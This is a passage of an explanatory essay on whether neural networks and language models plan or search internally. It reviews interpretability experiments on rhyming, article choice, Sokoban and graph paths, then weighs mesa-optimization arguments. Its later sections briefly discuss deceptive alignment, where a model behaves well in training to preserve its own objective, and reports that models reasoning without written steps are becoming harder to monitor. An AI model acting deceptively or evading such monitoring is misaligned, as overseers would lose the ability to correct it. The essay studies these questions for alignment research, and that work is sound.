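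|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break; none of the other seven models exceeded 7% there. Probes could also read the information there in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but those models still relied on the last word of the first line. Two controls, which replaced the activations with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence, rarely produced the other rhyme.

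Patching one layer at a time showed that the information moves from the last word to the line break within Gemma-3-27B. Up to about layer 30, patching the last word redirected the rhyme. In later layers this mostly stopped working, and patching the line break began to work, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. The 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the five pairs differed a lot.

Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them attend almost exclusively to the last word of the first line. Patching those three had almost no effect, but patching all five redirected 46% of continuations. In a stricter test, Ma and Rui changed only the information that these heads receive from the last word. This redirected 57% of continuations, about nine tenths of the 63% peak. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

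A model could produce the high rates in the first column without planning. Replacing "fright" with "fear" in its activations is much like changing the first line of the poem, so a model that retrieves the rhyme only when it has to produce the rhyming word would also respond to the change. The result for Gemma-3-27B is more suggestive of planning, but the five heads involved may only copy a rhyming sound to the line break, without selecting a word. Ma and Rui also point out that this information might affect the output only when an experimenter inserts it. Their measure counts only final rhymes, so it doesn't measure whether the earlier words lead up to them.

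### Whether the earlier words lead up to the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a suitable context for the word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it isn't planning backward. Forward and backward planning together are a form of look-ahead. They don't require the model to evaluate where different continuations lead, so they aren't planning in the stricter sense used for the Sokoban agent.

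The choice between "a" and "an" is the shortest test of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models incomplete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Removing these features reduced the probability of "an", and strengthening them raised it, even in models that usually failed.

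The "accountant" features promote "an" mostly through intermediate features that select the article, rather than directly because the two words often occur together. Changing the "accountant" features while keeping all other features fixed had a much weaker effect on "an" than changing them and letting the other features respond.

Rhymes require more preparation, and two studies of them reached different conclusions. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model by averaging its activations over lines that end in one rhyme and over lines that end in another, then adding the difference to the activations at the end of a new line. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and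 Gemma3 27B.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model finish the second line. Without the first line, only the words leading up to the rhyme could suggest it. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. If a model had originally written the line while being steered towards another rhyme, it produced that new rhyme about as often. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning exists even in models with a billion parameters.

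Hanna and Ameisen found that models writing couplets do forward planning, which means choosing a rhyme in advance, but little backward planning, which means choosing earlier words that lead up to it. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words before it changed too. They then removed the last word and steered the models towards the new rhyme again. The models produced it equally often after the new words and after the original ones, so the new words did not lead up to it any better.

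Both studies included Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't account for the whole difference. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering itself makes the new rhyme more likely, which could hide a small contribution from the words before it. They also changed only the features that a simple rule identified as representing rhyming sounds, and the rule missed many. Maar and colleagues' method detects smaller effects but may count some unrelated to planning. For example, "night", "light" and "bright" have related meanings as well as a common sound. The topic of a line about the moon may make one of them more likely, and steering could change the topic along with the rhyme.

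The results are more consistent about where the rhyme information is. Two methods showed that Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information at the line break and that the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models hardly do. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Gemma2 9B uses it there and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Nobody has yet identified a difference in design or training that explains it.

### Several candidates, but no known comparison

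At the line break, Haiku has active features for both "rabbit" and "habit", so it holds two candidates. This would count as search only if Haiku also evaluated them and used the result to choose. Instead, each group of features could promote its own word as strongly as the rhyme and the topic suggest, and Haiku would output the word with more support. Haiku used "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", which shows that the alternative was available but not that Haiku had compared the two.

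A more informative experiment would use a rhyme that looks good at first but is hard to reach with a sensible sentence. If the model searches, its activation for that word should fall after it has computed that the word is hard to reach and before it writes the line. If the word stays active until the model has started a line it can't finish sensibly, the model has a target but doesn't evaluate how to reach it.

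In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for unused alternatives in small transformers they had trained to find paths through graphs. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. They compressed the network's activations before its answer into a short code and did the same for each path. They then measured the mutual information between the activation code and each path's code, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

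In graphs the network solved, the activations contained 7.60 times as much information about the correct path it did not output as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. The network therefore encodes more than the path it is about to write. But the measurement is a correlation averaged over many graphs, and it does not show that the network uses the other correct path, compares it with the one it writes or rejects it. A network that traces every route back from the goal would encode both paths without ranking them.

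The same method shows that how far ahead a network prepares depends on its task. For artificial sentences that follow a grammar, the information about later computations had fallen to about a fifth by the tenth token. For paths, it stayed high, and in short paths it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that this resembles working backwards from the goal, as the transformers trained on trees and graphs do.

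Language models also seem to use separate mechanisms for different kinds of look-ahead. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads carry most of the rhyme information to later words but contribute little when the model chooses "a" or "an" to go before the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and describe Qwen3's planning abilities as piecemeal. A general search procedure would use the same components to compare candidates in both tasks. The evidence so far better fits a set of learned ways to prepare for later words, each covering a common kind of text.

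### Searching in writing

A language model can still search in the text it writes. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, modern reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Given the 5 by 5 maze with the extra wall, such a model might write that going down leads to a dead end after four cells, then return to the start and follow the path to the right. This is a search because the model generates two routes, evaluates them and chooses one.

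The model can do all of that iteratively, over many forward passes, even if each pass is amortized. One pass might recognize the next open cell, another might recognize a dead end, and a third might produce the words "go back to the start" because they usually follow a dead end. Each could be a learned response. The text holds the intermediate results, like the numbers pencilled on the grid in the wavefront method.

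Writing also removes a limit that pre-caching can't. In a transformer, each layer can read earlier tokens only as the layer below left them. A result from the last layer therefore can't return to the first layer at the next token, unless the model writes it down. Pre-caching spreads work over many tokens, but no chain of dependent steps can be longer than the number of layers. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so if it writes 1,000 tokens, its final answer can depend on a chain of up to 80,000. (The link is narrow, since choosing one of about 128,000 possible tokens conveys at most 17 bits. Looped models avoid this by passing on their whole state.)

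If a model that writes out its reasoning can decide how much to write, its total time isn't constant. This answers an objection that Maar and colleagues cite from a 2024 paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, that a system which spends constant time on each token can't reason in a principled way on its own.

Written reasoning can look like a search without being one. Turpin and colleagues (2023), cited by Maar and colleagues, found that models biased towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations that justified it. Such a model already has its answer in some form and writes towards it, as Haiku writes towards "rabbit". To find out whether the written steps affect the answer, researchers have to change them and check whether the answer changes.

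A model's explanation of its method can also be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95 and explained that it had worked step by step, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The attribution graph instead showed two parallel pathways. One used a heuristic to estimate the sum, and the other looked up a memorized fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5.

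### Hard problems without written steps

Models can also take several steps without writing them down. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, though the graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The two steps don't amount to a search, because each could be a lookup and Haiku has no alternatives to compare.

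Newer models can solve much harder maths problems without written working. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes a test of this ability, and reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

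OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to reason without written steps to pretraining, the first stage of training. Models that predict text better are also better at this kind of reasoning, and some architectural changes improve it too.

A correct answer without written steps therefore doesn't mean that the problem was easy or that the model had memorized the answer, but it doesn't show that the forward pass searches either. The 40 minutes measure how long a student would need, not how many steps the network carries out. A better-trained model may recognize a pattern where a student has to calculate, or it may compute more intermediate results in parallel while it reads the problem. To distinguish these, researchers would have to find the intermediate results and replace them, as they did with Texas and California.

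## Whether internal search brings an internal goal

A system that chooses between candidates must rank them by something, and in a trained network that something could be a goal nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues call the measure that training improves the base objective, and the measure by which a mesa-optimizer ranks its own candidates the mesa-objective. Their argument has four premises:

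1. Training can favour models that search.
2. A model that searches ranks candidates by a criterion inside it.
3. This criterion can differ from the base objective and still produce good results in training.
4. On new inputs, a capable searcher would then pursue the wrong thing, and do it well.

People still make this argument. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and calls mesa-optimizers likely in capable systems.

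### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues support the first premise with a small model. Suppose that a network faces N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response, and that training can do a fixed amount of optimization, P. Training can tune the responses directly, but then it has to divide its effort among all N. It can also build a search of strength x, which costs f(x) once and then helps in every situation. The optimization that each situation receives is:

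```
(P − f(x)) / N + x
```

They leave f open. With P = 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x², the best choices are:

| Situations (N) | Best search strength (x) | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With 10 situations, search is hardly worth building. With 200, all the effort should go into it.

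The assumption that the situations have nothing in common is doubtful. If they share regularities, a heuristic tuned for one also helps with others, so training doesn't have to tune a separate heuristic for each of the N situations. For example, dead-end filling solves every maze without loops.

The other main argument for the premise is based on compression. A list of every turn in one long maze can be longer than a general method for finding paths. If training favours short descriptions, training on that single maze could produce a solver for all mazes. However, limits on running time favour heuristics over search. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, and a search algorithm may be useless until most of its parts are in place.

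This last obstacle can evidently be overcome. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the competition between directions in the Sokoban network took shape within the first 19 million of 2 billion training moves.

In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar point for a simplified transformer. Their agent explores a tree that it can't see all of at once. At each node, it learns only whether the node is a branching point, a wrong leaf or the goal, and it receives a reward only at the goal. Training on trees of depth one and then two produces a depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end and backs up if it fails. One attention head tracks the branches already tried, and another detects failure and makes the agent back up. The policy also succeeds on deeper trees.

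So training can produce search. But the proof covers search through moves in an environment, over many forward passes, and doesn't establish how often large networks learn to search within one pass.

### Whether a search needs a goal inside the network

The same transformer counts against the second premise because it can search for a goal without representing one. Yang and colleagues specify weights that carry out the search, and every weight attached to the "goal" label is zero. The network responds only to failures and to branches it has tried. It doesn't need to respond to the goal because the environment ends the episode there.

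Still, if a network compares several candidates internally and outputs one, something inside it has to favour that one. But this can be much less than a goal. The graph-searching transformers described earlier only have to check which neighbour can reach the target node. The Sokoban network compares only directions at a single square.

Hubinger and colleagues are mainly worried about coherent objectives that a system pursues across many situations. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect such objectives, but acknowledge in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them. *Searching for Search*, a post from 2022, adds that we know little about which search algorithms networks learn, and that the possibilities are much wider than the usual examples. So even if we confirmed that a network searches, we still wouldn't know what kind of criterion it uses.

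### How the criterion could come apart from the training objective

The third premise is easier to defend. Training selects a network by its outputs, so it can't distinguish between two criteria that lead to the same outputs during training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent with the second criterion would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

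More varied training would help here, since a few blue doors would separate the two criteria. But training may favour a substitute even if the data could rule it out, because the substitute takes less computation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing a toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who feels pain doesn't need this reasoning, because evolution has in effect done it already. A system that searches can likewise have an amortized criterion, which works only while the substitute remains linked to the original goal.

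Not every network that searches stores its target, though. A maze solver that reads the goal from the grid has no built-in target cell, but it can still fail by learning to recognize the goal by the wrong feature, such as its colour.

The fourth premise requires the ability to find good actions to carry over to new inputs better than the criterion does. This is plausible for a general search, because it works out an action for each case using whatever criterion it has. But the networks in earlier sections often failed altogether on unfamiliar inputs, and a network that fails this way isn't pursuing a goal. The search also has to control the output, but Leela sometimes finds a winning sacrifice and then plays a safer move.

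In the most worrying case, known as deceptive alignment, a model understands that it is being trained and behaves well so that training won't change its objective. This requires an objective that extends beyond the current input. Neither of the two best-studied claims of mesa-optimization involves such an objective.

### An objective that lasts for one sequence

One claim comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They extended the earlier work on in-context regression to transformers trained only to predict the next element of a sequence. A hidden rule generates each sequence by turning one state into the next. They propose that the network fits a linear model Φ to the sequence so far by reducing this loss:

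```
L(Φ) = ½ × Σ (next element − Φ × current element)²
```

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, the loss is 10.5 × (2 − Φ)². It is lowest at Φ = 2, which gives the prediction 16. For 27, 9, 3, the best Φ is 1/3.

To compute this with attention, a token has to contain both its own element and the previous one. The input doesn't provide such pairs, but once the network was trained, a probe could read the previous element almost perfectly from the first layer's output, so the network had learned to build them. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to take one gradient step on a loss of this kind, given a condition on how the sequences begin. The trained transformer recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition.

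von Oswald and colleagues call this process a mesa-optimizer to emphasize that training produced it and nobody built it in. The internal loss can even differ from the base objective in a way that matters. Training rewards correct predictions of the next element, while the internal loss measures the fit to past ones. If the hidden rule changed halfway through a sequence, the network would fit a mixture of the old rule and the new one.

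The result would only be a bad prediction. Each sequence has its own loss, and no preference carries over to the next. As in the simpler regression networks, the weights in the proposed construction contain the gradient of the loss, and the network never needs to compute the loss itself. This is mesa-optimization only in a weak sense, and Taufeeque and colleagues agree that it isn't agentic behaviour.

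### Whether the Sokoban network has its own objective

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say their own network settles that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They cite its internal planning and what they regard as a learned value function that differs from the training reward. The reward was +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every move. The activity in the path channels doesn't reflect the penalty for each move. In the experiment with two partly built routes, the network kept the longer one, although its six extra moves would reduce the reward by 0.6. The researchers describe the difference from the training reward as benign.

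There is some reason to call this activity an explicitly represented objective, because it functions as a score when directions compete.

But the same activity represents the plan, so the network has no separate standard for checking it. A value function also estimates how well an action serves an objective, so it is not quite an objective itself. The best candidates for the objective are the kernels that start routes at the targets, and they get the targets' positions from the board.

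The missing penalty per move is weak evidence of a different goal, because the network normally favours short routes, as breadth-first search does without storing any penalties. It kept the longer route only after the researchers had given that route a head start. This could reflect a different objective or a flaw in an approximate search that pursues the original one, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the network's separate output for predicting reward counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, information about route length is available elsewhere in the network.

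It seems fair to call this network a mesa-optimizer if the definition allows a criterion spread over many local comparisons. But that doesn't give it the kind of goal that worries people, because its criterion concerns routes on a Sokoban board, and each new board supplies the targets. The published interventions changed the directions of planned moves, not the targets. A better test would be to change where the network represents a target while leaving the board unchanged, and see whether it plans to push boxes to the new location. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are internally optimizing a goal.

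### Whether amortized systems are safer

Some AI safety researchers distinguish direct from amortized optimization because they expect the two to fail differently. Given enough computing time, a direct optimizer can find actions unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortized system generalizes from its training data, so on this view its behaviour should stay closer to what it learned, sudden jumps in ability are less likely, and developers can make it safer by choosing the data well. In chess, for example, a tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas a network without search has to learn from millions of games.

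One reply is that a system can pursue a goal competently without searching for ways to achieve it. The network that steered a mouse to the top right corner did so in mazes it had never seen, and nobody has shown that it compares routes. If the training data show skilled pursuit of some goal, a network that imitates them well will pursue that goal too, which makes choosing the data well as hard as choosing the objective.

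Another difficulty is that an agent that stays close to learned behaviour at every step may still behave in unfamiliar ways over many steps. Yang and colleagues' agent computes each move as a learned response in one forward pass, so it is amortized move by move. Together, though, the moves form a search that works on trees deeper than any in training.

Hybrids are also easy to build. A developer can train a language model to produce answers that a scoring model rates highly, which amortizes the search for good answers. The developer can instead leave the model unchanged, generate a hundred answers and keep the highest-rated one, which is direct optimization and takes only a few lines of code. Leela's tree search similarly adds direct optimization to a policy network. Supporters of the distinction mostly accept this, and some expect advanced AI to be a mainly amortized hybrid. For such a system,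 asking whether the network searches internally covers only part of the risk.

### Redirecting a search

If a network did contain a general search, its developers might be able to use it. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes to "retarget the search" in three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of what we want it to aim for, such as what the user intends.
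2. Find its internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

This would remove the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, because people would set the mesa-objective directly. They would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Wentworth also expects developers would have to repeat the procedure during training, before a badly aimed search could do harm.

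The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target and that its search is general enough to accept a new target. The second assumption requires modularity, meaning that the goal is stored separately from the search process, as in a navigation program where one can type in another address.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted this in the discussion that followed. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might examine ten or a million, in which case the heuristics that propose those plans do most of the selecting. If somebody changed the criterion for the final choice, the heuristics would still propose plans suited to the old goal. Another participant gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. If its goal were to collect as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its search would still run, but its heuristics for which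 moves tend to win would be of little use and its endgame tables would need recomputing.

Wentworth replied that a searcher can derive heuristics for new goals by dropping constraints. In the 5 by 5 maze, ignoring the walls gives an estimate of six moves from the start to the goal, and the same rule gives four moves to the top right corner. People also take on new goals all the time, such as Wentworth's colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice. A search that can take on new goals in this way calls itself to solve subproblems, so redirecting it would only require changing the goal of the outermost call. Shah accepted that a network could be built like this but still expected real systems to be tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

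The known cases mostly support Shah:

| System | What people can redirect | What stands in the way of a general change |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent maze solvers | The goal cell, by changing the input | They only find paths |
| Trained planners in the spacetime attractor research | The rewards, by changing the input | They only plan moves between places |
| Sokoban network | Planned routes and moves | Its kernels encode how boxes move |
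| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing verse | The last word of a line, in 70% of poems | Nobody has shown that it searches |
| Leela | The weight given to the opponent's threats | Nobody has found a goal stored apart from its chess knowledge |

The planners in the second row come closest to the modular design, because they receive the goal separately from the connections that store the maze's layout. But their designers built in that separation by supplying the rewards as their own input, so these planners provide little evidence about whether training alone would produce it. In all these systems, the new target is also of a kind the network already handled, such as another cell, route or word. Making a search pursue "what the user intends" would be a much larger change.

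Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) still ends with retargeting the search. It treats the first assumption as the main bottleneck and describes how networks represent the structure of the world as a wide open question. One reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI may not naturally form them. If so, finding a general search would not be enough to retarget it, because the network might contain no suitable concept to use as the target.
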